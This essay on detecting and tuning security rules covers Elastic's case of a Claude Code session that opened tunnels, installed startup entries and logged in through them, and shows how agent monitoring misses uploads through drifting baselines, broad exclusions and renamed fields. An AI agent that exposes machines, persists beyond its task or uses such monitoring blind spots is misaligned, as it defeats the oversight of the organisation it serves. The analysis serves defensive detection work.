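A volume limit is based on past behaviour, but an agent's behaviour can change as soon as it gets a new tool. If the team in the example connects its agents to a tool that uploads screen recordings of tests, the average outbound volume might rise from 20 MB to 80 MB a day and the standard deviation from 5 MB to 20 MB. The old limit of 35 MB would then trigger an alert nearly every day.

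The team could recalculate the limit every day from the previous 30 days. After a week, this window would contain 23 old days and 7 new ones, with an average of 34 MB and a standard deviation of about 27.5 MB:

34 + 3 × 27.5 ≈ 117 MB

The same calculation gives the other limits in the table. The last column shows how much extra data would have to leave on an average day to raise an alert.

| Time | Average day | Limit | Extra data needed for an alert |
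|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new tool | 20 MB | 35 MB | More than 15 MB |
| First day with the tool | 80 MB | 35 MB | None |
| After 7 days | 80 MB | 117 MB | More than 37 MB |
| After 21 days | 80 MB | 159 MB | More than 79 MB |
| After 30 days | 80 MB | 140 MB | More than 60 MB |

A leak of 30 MB would have raised an alert before the change but would no longer do so a week after it. The limit rises quickly because mixing quiet old days with busy new ones increases the standard deviation as well as the average. After three weeks, the limit is higher than it will be once the old days have left the window. The false alerts also fade within about a week, whether or not anyone has checked what the new tool uploads.

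New machines, infrequently used services and new working hours cause similar problems. On a new laptop, every combination of machine, program and domain is new, so familiar services can raise alerts again. With a seven-day window, a service that the developer uses once a month counts as new each time. If agents begin to work overnight, a rule on traffic outside office hours will alert every night until someone changes the hours. The rule will then no longer alert on a real leak at night.

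In *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, Sysdig researchers Hernández and Lo Prete (2026) consider baselines a poor fit for agents in general, because an agent's behaviour changes with every prompt. They compare agents to people using a computer. They still consider behavioural profiles promising, but describe them as an unsolved problem.

Teams can record some of the changes that make a baseline out of date. Sysdig's *Reference Library for Coding Agent Falco Threat Detection Rules* has a field for tool servers newly added to an agent's configuration. A team could review its volume limit whenever a new entry appears in that field, before the limit is recalculated to include the extra traffic.

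### Elastic's tunnel case

In July 2026, Elastic investigated many alerts from a Mac on which a developer used Claude Code, but could not reach a clear verdict. On 23 July, a Claude Code session had opened tunnels from the machine. A tunnel program connects to an outside service, which gives an application on the computer a public web address. Developers use tunnels to share unfinished work, but a tunnel can also let an intruder reach the machine.

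The sensor had been raising alerts on the same Mac since 20 July:

| Date | Alerts and other records | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Malicious-file alerts on programs for private networks (VPNs), and alerts on commands that gather system information | Commercial VPN programs can trigger such alerts |
| 21 July | An alert on a Python script that contacted an analytics address; a change to Claude Code's memory file by the general utility `cat` | The script seemed to fetch data, and the agent may have been updating its own notes |
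| 22 July | A sharp rise in records of programs started by AI tools | Most such programs are ordinary developer tools |
| 23 July | Logins through tunnel addresses, a tunnel program, new startup entries, and a malicious-file alert on a second tunnel program | The developer may have been running a private dashboard |

Analysts arrived at the session of 23 July by two routes. One began with the poor reputation of a domain contacted by a program below the agent, and the other with a group of endpoint alerts. Five production rules had fired:

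- *Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Top Level Domain* fired on the login stage, which used addresses under `lhr.life`.
- *Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Web Service* fired when a tunnel program contacted Cloudflare's free tunnel service.
- *Persistence via GenAI Tool* fired when the session installed startup entries to keep the tunnels running.
- *Process Discovery via Built-In Applications* fired when the session checked which related programs were running.
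- *GenAI or MCP Server Child Process Execution* recorded programs that the agent had started.

Elastic treats the last of these as background information because the rule fires on harmless commands such as `git status`. It also fired when a program read Claude Code's own access token from the Mac's password store, which is documented behaviour even though it looks alarming.

The two network rules fire for any program that meets their conditions, so analysts had to trace the connection to the agent through the process ancestry. Free tunnel services also issue temporary host names, so almost every new tunnel counts as a new destination. The first rule is also broad in the domains it covers. The current version of Elastic's *Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Top Level Domain* (2025) lists 44 domain endings, including the national domains of India and South Korea and `.life`, which small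 businesses may use, according to the rule's notes.

Most of the evidence had two plausible explanations. The session sent a user name and password to a tunnel address and then retrieved figures labelled "spend" and "ads". An intruder might have been logging in to someone else's application, or the developer might have been testing an advertising dashboard through its public address. The session also repeated a request until the login page answered. Malware contacting its operator can look like this, but so can a script waiting for a service to start. A status message in Russian meant only "check", so it was weak evidence of a foreign attacker. The tunnel domains' bad reputation was also weak evidence, because many unrelated people use the same services.

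The sensor had not captured the tunnel program's arguments, so Elastic could only reconstruct a typical command. More importantly, the two explanations differ mainly in who owned the dashboard and whether the developer had permission to publish it, which network and process records don't contain. Claude Code's own log could have included the developer's prompt if an administrator had switched on prompt logging, but Elastic reports neither a prompt nor an explanation from the developer.

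Elastic does not conclude that anyone stole data, and it recommends that analysts record both explanations. It would still keep such alerts at high severity, because the tunnel can expose an administrative application to the internet even if the developer meant no harm. This seems right for deciding what to investigate, but it doesn't help a team measure precision, because the alerts correctly identify risky exposure but may or may not identify attacks.

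The agent's presence in the process ancestry was also weak evidence of an attack. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Found Triggering Endpoint Security Rules Built to Catch Attackers* (2026) reports that the security company Sophos examined a week of its own endpoint data and found that coding agents doing ordinary work had set off rules written for human intruders, for example by decrypting browser credentials or writing to the startup folder. Elastic advises looking at the sequence of events, because a tunnel, a login through it and a startup entry that keeps it open are more informative together than any one of them alone.

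No single Elastic rule covered that sequence. Even the November 2026 version of Elastic's ancestry rule would have combined only part of it, because it counts only alerts from the endpoint sensor, not those from the two network rules, and excludes *Persistence via GenAI Tool* by name. Ancestry had also become less reliable by the end of the session, because some of the second tunnel program's activity appeared under `launchd`, the macOS program that starts background services, and no longer under a shell.

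### What Sysdig added for coding agents

Sysdig begins with how to recognise an agent. Hernández and Lo Prete ran Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI and recorded their system calls, the requests that programs make to the core of the operating system. In one session, an agent ran a command and returned the result to the model five times in ten seconds. The developer saw one response, while the system recorded 64 program starts.

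The three agents look different in these records. Claude Code runs as a bundled program based on Bun, a system for running JavaScript. Codex CLI is a separate compiled program with its own path. Gemini CLI is a script that runs inside Node.js, which many unrelated programs also use, so its process may appear as `node`. A rule that looks for a process called `gemini-cli`, one of the names on Elastic's list, could therefore miss it. Hernández and Lo Prete instead identify each agent by its installation path and process ancestry, which they had to work out separately for each product.

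The fields that Sysdig now documents let any rule use this identification. The software recognises the agent when the first process of a session starts and links the processes below it to that session. A rule can then attribute a `curl` command several levels down to Claude Code without listing every program an agent might start. A session identifier also links system events to the agent's tool calls, which addresses part of the gap between instructions and effects that Zheng and colleagues described.

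According to Hernández and Lo Prete, many existing rules needed no change. They name rules for reverse shells (connections that give someone elsewhere a command line on the machine), data exfiltration and attempts to gain higher privileges. Carter (2026), in *Runtime security for AI coding agents*, adds rules for altered program files and persistence (changes that keep a program running after a restart). These rules describe what a process does, so they apply equally to a person, malware and an agent.

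The new rules cover four situations that the older ones did not address specifically:

- Someone installs a coding agent, which may be unexpected on a production server.
- A program outside the agent's own process family reads or changes the agent's configuration folder, where access tokens are stored.
- An agent reads a sensitive file.
- Someone starts an agent with an option that switches off its safety controls.

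None of the four rules checks outbound traffic. They can warn earlier, because an agent has to read a secret before sending it, but detecting the transfer still depends on the existing exfiltration rules.

In the tunnel case, some of the developer's Claude Code sessions used an option that skips permission prompts, so Sysdig's fourth rule could have raised an alert before the agent ran its first command. But developers also use this option to save time, and the alert alone would not have shown whether that was the reason here. The configuration rule might have missed the change to Claude Code's memory file on 21 July. If the agent had started the `cat` process that wrote to the file, the change would have come from within the agent's process family and the rule would not have fired.

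Falco rules can also check an agent's action before it happens. Falco's *Introducing Prempti* describes a tool that applies them to tool calls and whose default rules cover exfiltration, among other threats. It could stop an upload that the other rules would only report.

Hernández and Lo Prete say that Sysdig tuned the new rules on production workloads and added exceptions, but they don't report how many alerts remained. The older rules need regular tuning too. On 23 December 2025 alone, Sysdig changed three of them, including one for reverse shells, to reduce false positives.

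## Nine years of revisions to public detection rules

Elastic and Sysdig publish changes to some of their rules, but companies seldom do this for the rules they run internally, because the rules reveal what a company can and can't detect. Two public collections keep every past version, so researchers can trace a rule's changes over the years and check when it gained or lost conditions or stopped alerting on something.

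### Comparing 6,859 rule histories

One collection belongs to Sigma. Practitioners from many organisations contribute to it and review one another's work, and anyone can report a false alarm. The other belongs to Splunk, which sells a SIEM. Splunk's threat research team writes and maintains the rules and distributes them as a free application. Splunk counts 1,943 detections in version 5.17.0.

*Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) examines both collections as they stood on 10 April 2026. Sigma's history begins in December 2016 and Splunk's in December 2018, although Splunk had already been developing rules internally. Together the collections contain 6,859 rule histories, 4,204 from Sigma and 2,655 from Splunk. Each history follows one rule through changes of name and location. If a maintainer splits a rule, the part most similar to the original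 continues its history and the other parts start new ones.

A plain text comparison would report many differences that don't matter, such as a new description or a different order of conditions. Long and Evans therefore translated the Sigma rules into Splunk's query language and turned the conditions of every version into a tree. Each leaf is a single test, for example that a program's path ends in `certutil.exe`, and the branches combine the tests with AND, OR and NOT. They sorted the parts of each tree into a fixed order so that versions differing only in arrangement would have identical trees.

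A matching procedure then pairs the leaves of the old tree with those of the new one. It first pairs tests that occur exactly once in each version and uses these pairs to match the groups that contain them. Within those groups it pairs repeated tests, and finally tests whose values differ slightly. Any unpaired leaf is an addition or a removal.

Only about 9% of the 146,566 revisions changed a rule's conditions. Those 12,902 revisions are spread across more than half the rules:

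| Measure | Counted among | Sigma | Splunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions revised at least once | All rules | 56.0% | 56.2% |
| Median time to the first such revision | Revised rules | 60 days | 148 days |
| First such revision after more than two years | Revised rules | 8.0% | 14.4% |
| Any such revision more than two years after creation | Rules with at least three years of history | 30.1% | 32.1% |

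The histories can't show whether the other 44% were accurate from the start or whether few people used them.

A team that plans to tune a rule only for its first few months will often need to revise it later. For example, one Splunk rule reports when certain system programs start PowerShell, a Windows command shell. Its conditions stayed the same for ten quarters. A maintainer then added an exclusion for Microsoft's software distribution tool, which had been causing false alarms, and the maintainers reorganised the whole rule seven quarters later.

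### Wider coverage or fewer false alarms

To find out why rules change, Long and Evans gave GPT-5 each pair of successive versions of a rule and asked whether the revision expanded coverage, reduced false positives or did both. They also let it answer that the text didn't provide enough evidence.

| Label | Sigma | Splunk |
|---|---|---|
| Wider coverage | 41.3% | 35.9% |
| Fewer false positives | 30.2% | 18.0% |
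| Both at once | 12.0% | 11.4% |
| Not enough evidence | 16.5% | 34.6% |

Among rules with revised conditions, 29.8% in Sigma and 26.2% in Splunk's collection had at least one revision in each direction. The paper therefore states that a quarter to a third of rules alternate between the two aims, but the share of all rules, including those never revised, is about one in six for Sigma and one in seven for Splunk. At least half of the alternating rules changed direction only once, which could mean only that a maintainer wrote a broad rule and later tuned it.

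Other rules do go back and forth between versions. Splunk has a rule for new administrator accounts that relies on two Windows events, the creation of an account and its addition to the administrators' group. One version groups events that occur close together and can raise an alert when only one of the two is present. Another requires both. Maintainers replaced the first version with the second, changed back, and about 13 months later tried combining them. Long and Evans suggest that two separate rules might have solved the problem.

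The labels are less certain than the counts of revisions. Long and Evans checked that the model's answers agreed with one another and with the tree comparison. They also read some disputed cases by hand, but they report no precision or recall against human labels. An edit's purpose can also be unclear from its text. In December 2021, a Sigma rule for Mimikatz, a tool that steals login credentials, gained about 180 search terms. Two weeks later, a maintainer removed about 150 of them because searching for so many slowed systems down.

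The timing of edits gives some support to the idea that false alarms drive the quicker ones. In Sigma, the median gap between successive false-positive fixes is 32 days, compared with 125 days between expansions. False alarms show up as soon as people use a rule, while an expansion usually has to wait until someone learns of a new threat.

### The AWS access-key rule

A rule's conditions can also change repeatedly while its purpose stays the same. In Amazon's cloud service, AWS, an access key lets a program act with a user's permissions. One Splunk rule looks for one user creating a key for another. Patel of Splunk notes in the rule's description that an intruder can use such keys to stay in the account or to exfiltrate data.

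Long and Evans found nine occasions on which this rule changed and the next revision restored its earlier structure. They fall into three episodes.

In July 2021, four consecutive versions switched between `userName` and `userIdentity.userName` as the field for the person creating the key. Each switch back came within hours. The maintainers seem to have been unsure which name was right. The choice mattered because a rule that reads an empty field can stop producing alerts without an error message.

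Between March and July 2022, the rule alternated between two ways of comparing the names. One compared them directly. The other set a variable to 1 if the names matched and 0 if they differed, then kept the events with a 0. The first attempt at the second method swapped the 1 and the 0. With the same final step, the rule would have reported people who created keys for themselves and ignored anyone who created a key for someone else. A maintainer soon corrected the error, and Patel's version of 3 March 2022 has the correct values.

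In July 2024, the stray word "change" slipped into the query, where it became an extra search term. The next revision removed it.

Nominal coverage would have stayed the same throughout, because the rule existed and kept its technique tag. The practical damage was probably small, since the current version of Splunk's *AWS CreateAccessKey* is a hunting query, which analysts run by hand and which raises no alert. But while the rule was inverted, an analyst could have received a list of ordinary events and concluded that nothing was wrong.

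In March 2022, Patel's version of the rule excluded keys created through Amazon's web console. The current version no longer has that exclusion, so it covers those events too. Sigma's maintainers, by contrast, rarely remove exclusions.

### Two ways to add an exclusion

Sigma has its own rule for access keys, which faloker (2020), in *AWS IAM Backdoor Users Keys*, wrote and which maintainers last changed in August 2026. It shows how a Sigma rule represents an exclusion:

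| Part | What it contains | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `selection` | The event comes from Amazon's identity service and has the name `CreateAccessKey` | Picks out the creation of keys |
| `filter_main_same_user` | The creator's identifier contains the name of the key's owner | Picks out people who create keys for themselves |
| `condition` | `selection and not 1 of filter_main_*` | Alerts on the selection unless a block whose name starts with `filter_main_` also matches |

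A block that tests several fields matches only if every test succeeds, but a field with a list of values needs only one of them to match. According to the rule's notes, the filter can't handle every way of naming users, so some people who create their own keys will still trigger an alert.

Dhananjeyan and U studied what happens to exclusions after maintainers add them. They used the Sigma histories that Long and Evans had prepared, and first reran the earlier analysis to check that it gave the published results. About one in five current Sigma rules has an exclusion.

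A maintainer can add an exception to a rule as a new clause. One rule detects when somebody deletes or disables important scheduled tasks in Windows, including those of Microsoft's Defender antivirus. Defender removes and recreates its own tasks during upgrades, so each upgrade raised an alert. In December 2022, a maintainer added a filter for account names that end in `$`, which belong to computers rather than people, and changed the condition from `selection` to `selection and not filter`.

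Maintainers can instead add a value to an existing list. Another rule detects programs that read the memory of the Windows process that handles logins, because attackers can steal credentials from it. One of the rule's filters listed three programs that had caused false alarms. In November 2021, a maintainer added a fourth in a one-line edit that did not update the rule's modification date.

A structural comparison doesn't identify this second kind of edit as a narrowing. In Long and Evans's tree, the list is one leaf before and after the edit, so the procedure pairs the two versions and records that a value changed, but not whether the rule now matches fewer events.

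The first method is almost as easy in newer rules. With a condition such as `not 1 of filter_main_*`, a maintainer can add a filter block without editing the condition line. Removing a block takes more work because the maintainer has to find out why it was added and whether that reason still applies.

### A test for narrowing

Dhananjeyan and U count three things in each version of a rule:

- Eₚ is the number of different conditions in its exclusions.
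- Eᵥ is the number of values in those conditions.
- Sₚ is the number of selection conditions, leaving out any that match everything.

With Δ for the change from one version to the next, a revision counts as a narrowing if

(ΔEₚ > 0, or ΔEₚ = 0 and ΔEᵥ > 0) and ΔSₚ ≤ 0

The first part of the test requires the exclusions to gain a condition or a value. The second requires that the selection conditions don't increase. Without the second part, the test would misclassify a revision in which a maintainer extended a rule to a new type of event and added a filter to keep the extension from firing on empty fields. That rule gained an exclusion but covers more than before. The test puts 73 revisions into this category.

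To validate the test, Dhananjeyan labelled 120 revisions by hand without seeing the maintainers' explanations, and couldn't decide 27 of them from the text. The test had classified 58 of the other 93 as narrowings, and Dhananjeyan agreed on 48, a precision of 0.828 (95% confidence interval 0.711 to 0.904). The estimated recall is 0.911.

The recall figure is much less certain because it is extrapolated from 35 decided revisions that the test had not called narrowings. Only 13 of them came from by far the largest group, the 5,861 revisions in which the test found no change to the exclusions. None of the 13 was a narrowing. If 5% of that group were narrowings, a sample of 13 would still contain none about half the time, but recall would be only about 0.76.

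Maintainers' commit messages provide separate evidence for this. Terms such as "false positive" or "noisy" appear in 30.9% of the matched messages for narrowings, compared with 3.0% of those for revisions that neither added nor removed exclusions.

The test is known to misclassify some revisions. If a maintainer replaces two excluded programs with a whole folder, the counts fall and the revision looks like a widening. If a maintainer swaps one exclusion for another, the counts stay the same. Dhananjeyan and U point out that these errors make narrowing look rarer than it is. The test can also err in the other direction. It counts selection conditions but not the values inside them, so a revision that adds one exclusion, and also adds five file names to a selection list, would count as a narrowing even if the rule now matches more events.

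### An exclusion for a coding agent

The following invented rule reports connections from developers' machines to services for sharing files and text. `Image` is the path of the program that opened the connection.

```
selection:
  DestinationHostname|endswith:
    - '.filehost.example'
    - '.textshare.example'
filter_main_known_programs:
  Image|endswith:
    - '/firefox'
    - '/chrome'
condition: selection and not 1 of filter_main_*
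```

Suppose the rule raises 60 alerts a week, and 50 of them come from a coding agent that downloads test data from `testdata.filehost.example`. An analyst checks a few, finds them harmless and adds `'/codeagent'` to the list of known programs. Eₚ and Sₚ both stay at 1 while Eᵥ rises from 2 to 3, so the change counts as a narrowing under the test.

| Event | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The agent downloads test data from the file host | Alert | No alert |
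| The agent uploads a test report to the file host | Alert | No alert |
| The agent uploads customer records to the text-sharing site | Alert | No alert |
| The agent starts `curl`, which uploads customer records | Alert | Alert |
| A backup program uploads a folder to the file host | Alert | Alert |

The analyst meant to exclude only the first row. But the exclusion specifies only a program, not the destination or direction of the transfer, so it also excludes the next two rows. The fourth row still raises an alert because the connection record lists `curl`.

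The rule still produces about ten alerts a week, so it appears to work. If the agent later gains a tool that uploads files, the old exclusion also exempts those uploads, although nobody considered them when adding it. The edit may still be worthwhile because it shortens the queue.

A separate clause could remove the same 50 alerts at a lower cost:

```
filter_main_agent_test_data:
  Image|endswith: '/codeagent'
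  DestinationHostname: 'testdata.filehost.example'
```

Both tests have to succeed, so uploading customer records to the text-sharing site would raise an alert again. Only uploads to the test-data address would still raise no alert.

The narrower exclusion looks like the larger edit by the counts because it adds two conditions, while the broad version adds a single value. The test can show that a rule has narrowed, but the size of the edit doesn't indicate how much activity the rule no longer detects.

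### 1,642 additions and 304 withdrawals

Of the 8,234 Sigma revisions that changed conditions, the test flagged 1,642 as adding exclusions and 304 as removing them, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Given the test's measured precision, about 1,359 of the additions are genuine. In 503 of the 1,642 (31%), the maintainer only added a value to an existing list, which a purely structural comparison would have missed.

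The ratio is still 4.9 to 1 without the twenty busiest days, which often involved bulk edits, so those days alone don't explain the imbalance. The ratio rises to 13 to 1 when counted by rule. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions maintainers changed, 481 ended with more exclusions than they started with, 37 with fewer and 41 with the same number. Dhananjeyan and U call this pattern a ratchet, after the mechanism that turns only one way.

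Growth in the collection doesn't explain it either, because exclusions per rule also rose, from under 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026. The median rule was 492 days old when it gained an exclusion, and only 24% of exclusions were added in a rule's first 90 days.

The ratchet applies only to exclusions, not to whole rules. For about three-quarters of the 2,355 Sigma rules with revised conditions, the test found no net change to the exclusions in any revision. By GPT-5's labels, Sigma's maintainers expanded coverage in 3,289 revisions and reduced false positives in 2,401. A rule can gain exclusions for years and still detect more than its first version did if its selection grows faster. The ratio does show that maintainers rarely revisit exclusions.

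### How long exclusions last

Long and Evans found that when Sigma maintainers undid a change, they did so after a median of 114.5 hours. That figure covers only changes where the very next revision restored the earlier structure, so it leaves out exclusions that were never removed.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment, can include such cases. Suppose the records contain four exclusions:

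| Exclusion | What the records show |
|---|---|
| A | A maintainer removed it after 6 months |
| B | Still in force after 12 months, when the records end |
| C | A maintainer removed it after 24 months |
| D | Still in force after 36 months, when the records end |

The average lifetime of the removed exclusions is 15 months, but this ignores B and D. Counting B as removed after 12 months would also be wrong, because nobody removed it. The Kaplan–Meier method uses each exclusion for as long as the records follow it:

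S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

S(t) is the estimated share of exclusions still in force after time t. For each removal time up to t, dᵢ is the number removed and nᵢ is the number under observation just before that time. At 6 months, one of four exclusions is removed, which leaves 3/4. B leaves observation at 12 months but doesn't count as a removal. At 24 months, one of the two remaining exclusions is removed, so the estimate falls to 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, or 37.5%.

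The calculation assumes that exclusions with short records, such as B, will go on to last about as long as the others.

Dhananjeyan and U applied the method to 1,584 exclusions. Maintainers had removed 203 of them, and the other 1,381 were still in force when the records ended.

| Time since the addition | Estimated share still in force |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 96.6% |
| 6 months | 93.3% |
| 1 year | 89.9% |
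| 3 years | 86.7% |

About half of the removals came within six months and three-quarters within a year. After two years, removals almost stopped. The median lifetime is undefined because the share remaining never falls to one half.

In the study, an exclusion counts as removed when the number of exclusions in the rule returns to its earlier level. Removing a different exclusion can therefore register as a false removal, so Dhananjeyan and U call 86.7% a lower bound. But if a maintainer replaces one exclusion with another in the same revision, the number doesn't fall and the old exclusion still counts as in force, so the figure is better read as an estimate.

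There is no clear sign that maintainers revisit an exclusion sooner when it sits on the only rule for an ATT&CK technique, even though no other rule would catch what it misses. Of the 71 exclusions on such rules, 63 (89%) were still in force, compared with 1,093 of the 1,268 (86%) on rules with at least one alternative. A statistical comparison of the two survival curves gave p = 0.49, so a difference at least this large would be common even if the groups behaved alike. However, the smaller group had only eight removals, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. It also relies on the unchecked technique tags.

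Dhananjeyan and U suggest that exclusions last because people review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion prevents the alerts that might have led someone to reconsider the exclusion. The early removals fit this explanation, because the person who added an exclusion may notice a mistake soon afterwards. The study didn't test this explanation, and some exclusions surely remain because they are still correct.

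### Which exclusions to review first

One Sigma rule flags programs that load a Windows library for shadow copies, the snapshots that backup software uses to restore files. Ransomware also loads this library shortly before encrypting a disk. The rule has gained 27 exclusions, and 24 of them are still in force. The other three were removed and added back the same day with slightly different spelling.

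For the rule's first fifteen months, every exclusion named a particular program. In October 2022, a maintainer excluded everything in the standard Windows program folders. According to a comment in the rule, users should replace this exclusion with the exact applications they run. Three and a half years later, the exclusion was unchanged, so any organisation that installs the rule without editing it also excludes those folders.

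With thousands of exclusions in the collection, a general instruction to review them isn't much help. Dhananjeyan and U propose sorting them by two properties that anyone can read from the rule. The first is breadth, meaning whether the exclusion names one file or covers a whole folder or a loose pattern. The second is whether a program needs administrator rights to fit the exclusion. They classified 5,336 excluded file paths in this way:

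| | Administrator rights needed | Not needed |
|---|---|---|
| One specific file | 18.4%: leave alone | 50.5%: review later |
| A whole folder or loose pattern | 13.3%: review later | 12.3%: review first |

The remaining 5.5% fall outside these four groups. The first group to review contains 657 paths, while 984 paths are precise and protected enough to leave alone. A third criterion could be whether a rule is the only one for its technique, which a program could also calculate.

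The sorting can't identify which exclusions are wrong, because a broad exclusion may suit a company that runs the software everywhere and even a precise one may be a mistake. Someone who knows the environment has to decide whether each exclusion is appropriate.

The scheme covers file paths, but breadth matters equally for traffic rules. In the coding agent example, an exclusion that names only the program is broad because it covers every file host on the list. The version with the test-data address is much narrower. For traffic rules, a question similar to the one about administrator rights is whether the company controls the excluded destination. An exclusion for a cloud provider's entire domain would come before one for the company's own storage address.

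Dhananjeyan and U also suggest ways to prevent the backlog. Each exclusion could carry a review date. The system that handles proposed changes could warn the maintainer if a rule is the only one for its technique, and require an argument for any exclusion that is both broad and unprotected. One maintainer has already made this kind of repair unprompted, replacing five exclusions that were only bare file names with three full paths.

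### Exclusions that stay inside a company

Public histories record only part of a rule's tuning. Every Splunk rule ends with a filter that is empty at installation. Splunk's *Use ESCU tuning and filter macros to optimize detections* tells customers to put their own allowlists and thresholds in such settings, and Splunk says these changes stay local. Two companies with the same public version of the access-key rule may therefore be running different rules.

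Security Onion, a monitoring platform that includes Sigma rules, does something similar. If a company's nightly vulnerability scan sets off a rule, an administrator can write a filter for the scanner's address, and the platform adds `and not 1 of sofilter*` to the public rule's condition. Sigma introduced its own separate filter files in August 2024, which can apply one exclusion to many rules. Dhananjeyan and U warn that their data may lack exclusions of that kind.

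A company's rules may therefore have far more exclusions than the public versions, or the company may review them more carefully than volunteers can. Neither study measured alerts, so neither can show whether a revision made a rule better or worse. An exclusion that removes hundreds of false alarms and no real ones improves the rule, even though it counts as a narrowing in the test.

The public rules also deal mostly with events on individual computers. Of the exclusion conditions in the Sigma study, 86% concern programs, files or the Windows registry, and only 10% concern network addresses and names. Almost all of the nine years passed before coding agents were common, so the rates may not carry over to rules for agents. Public collections for agents are now appearing. For example, Sigma's project page lists Agent Threat Rules, an open format for threats to AI agents whose rules can be exported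 to Sigma.

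## Company monitoring systems: rules that can no longer fire

A rule can also stop alerting when the records it reads change, even if its text stays the same. This kind of failure doesn't appear in public rule histories because it happens inside one company's SIEM.

### How an unchanged rule stops matching

| What changes | Example | What reaches the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A log source stops sending | The log collector's password expires | No records |
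| A field gets a new name | `dest_host` becomes `server_address` | Records without the old field |
| The parser fails | A new date format confuses it, so the SIEM stores each record as plain text | Records without any fields |
| A product update changes the event | The agent logs one summary per session instead of one event per request | Fewer records with different contents |

The SIEM may report no error in any of these cases, because a query that finds nothing has still run correctly. The team also expects an empty result on a day without exfiltration.

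Suppose a coding agent logs each web request and puts the destination in a field called `dest_host`. A team runs this invented rule over each day's records. It is written in SQL, a common database language, and reports requests to destinations that are not on an allowlist:

```
SELECT * FROM agent_events
WHERE tool = 'web_request'
  AND dest_host NOT IN ('api.payments.example', 'pypi.org')
```

Version 1.9 of the agent renames the field to `server_address`. The database adds a column for the new name and leaves `dest_host` empty in new records. The same upload now looks like this:

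| | Version 1.8 | Version 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| `tool` | `web_request` | `web_request` |
| `dest_host` | `files.filehost.example` | Empty |
| `server_address` | No such column | `files.filehost.example` |
| Result | Alert | No alert |

SQL treats an empty value as unknown, so checking the destination against the allowlist gives neither true nor false. The query returns only records for which the whole condition is true, so it leaves this record out.

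If the update reaches the company's 40 machines over two days, the team might see these figures:

| Day | Machines on version 1.9 | Web requests logged | Requests with `dest_host` | Alerts | Query status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 4 | Succeeded |
| Tuesday | 20 | 1,180 | 590 | 2 | Succeeded |
| Wednesday | 40 | 1,210 | 0 | 0 | Succeeded |

The number of logged requests hardly changes, so the log source looks healthy. Tuesday looks like a quiet day.

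Some query languages treat a missing value as one that is not on the list. The same rule would then raise 1,210 alerts on Wednesday, and someone would investigate that morning. But if an analyst stopped these alerts by excluding records with an empty destination, the rule would again raise none. Renaming a field that is used only in an exclusion also makes a rule raise more alerts. Teams notice extra alerts quickly, so most of the failures that last are ones where a rule stops raising alerts.

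### CardinalOps' yearly counts of broken rules

CardinalOps, which sells software for checking the rules in a company's SIEM, has estimated how many rules can never fire. Its reports also give nominal coverage of ATT&CK techniques:

| Year | Broken rules | Nominal coverage | Rules examined | Log sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25% | 16% | – | – |
| 2022 | 15% | 20% | Thousands | Over 14,000 |
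| 2023 | 12% | 24% | Over 4,000 | Nearly 1 million |
| 2024 | 18% | 19% | Over 3,000 | 1.2 million |
| 2025 | 13% | 21% | Over 13,000 | 2.5 million |

The 2025 edition appears to be the latest. It covers hundreds of SIEM installations, according to BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (2025).

Detection rules failed to fire for much the same reasons in 2024 as in 2021. BetaNews' *Poor SIEM configuration puts enterprises at risk* (2021) reported two main causes: the SIEM had not extracted a field correctly, or a log source was not sending the required data. Security Boulevard's *We Love What's Broken … Yes, This Of Course Means SIEM!* (2024) lists misconfigured sources, missing fields and parsing errors.

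The share of broken rules in 2025 is about half that of 2021, but the sample changes each year, so the figures don't show a clean trend. In 2023, average coverage was 24% of ATT&CK's 196 techniques, or about 47, according to eSecurity Planet's *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 76 Percent of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*. A year later, it was 38 of 201, according to Alger's *Only 19% of MITRE ATT&CK tactics are covered by SIEMs* (2024). A different mix of companies is a more likely explanation for the drop than companies deleting their detections for nine techniques in a year.

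Rules in one company tend to break together, so the large number of rules doesn't solve this problem. If 3,000 rules broke independently, a figure of 18% would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. But if 200 of those rules belonged to one company and read the same log source, a failure of that source would raise the share of broken rules by almost 7 points, more than the difference between 2023 and 2024.

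CardinalOps also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a remedy (SiliconANGLE, 2023). In a datasheet, it asks potential customers whether infrastructure changes have broken any of their rules (CardinalOps, 2024). The figures are good evidence that the problem is common, but weaker evidence of how common it is in a typical company.

Low coverage and broken rules are partly separate problems. In 2024, CardinalOps estimated that companies covered 19% of techniques but could cover 87% with data they already collected. Most of that gap comes from rules nobody has written or switched on. A team can't calculate its remaining coverage by subtracting the share of broken rules, because a technique may have several rules or only one.

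### Simulated attacks in the Blue Report

Picus Security sells software that runs harmless simulated attacks, and its yearly Blue Report summarises the results from its customers. The 2025 and 2026 editions each cover January to June:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attacks | Over 160 million | Over 338 million |
| Attacks that the systems logged | 54% | 58% |
| Attacks that raised an alert | 14% | 14% |
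| Rule failures due to log collection | 50% | 41% |
| Rule failures due to performance issues | 24% | 49% |

The Hacker News (2025) describes the log-collection failures as missed sources, misconfigured collection software and wrong settings. *Fixing silent failures in security controls with adversarial exposure validation* (Help Net Security) lists inefficient rules among the performance issues. The 2026 figures come from Underhill's *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (2026).

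These percentages measure something different from CardinalOps' 13%. CardinalOps examines the configuration of a SIEM and counts the rules that can't fire. Picus simulates an attack and checks for a log record and an alert. The attack may raise no alert because the rule is broken, because no rule exists, or because the rule's conditions are too narrow. A broken rule doesn't affect the Picus result if nobody simulates the technique it covers.

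The 50% is a share of rule failures, not of all rules. The drop to 41% doesn't prove that log collection improved. Suppose 2025 had 100 failures, including 50 from log collection and 24 from performance issues. If log-collection failures stayed at 50 while performance failures rose to 60 and all others fell to 12, log collection would account for 41% of the 122 failures. The rise in logged attacks from 54% to 58% is better evidence of a small improvement.

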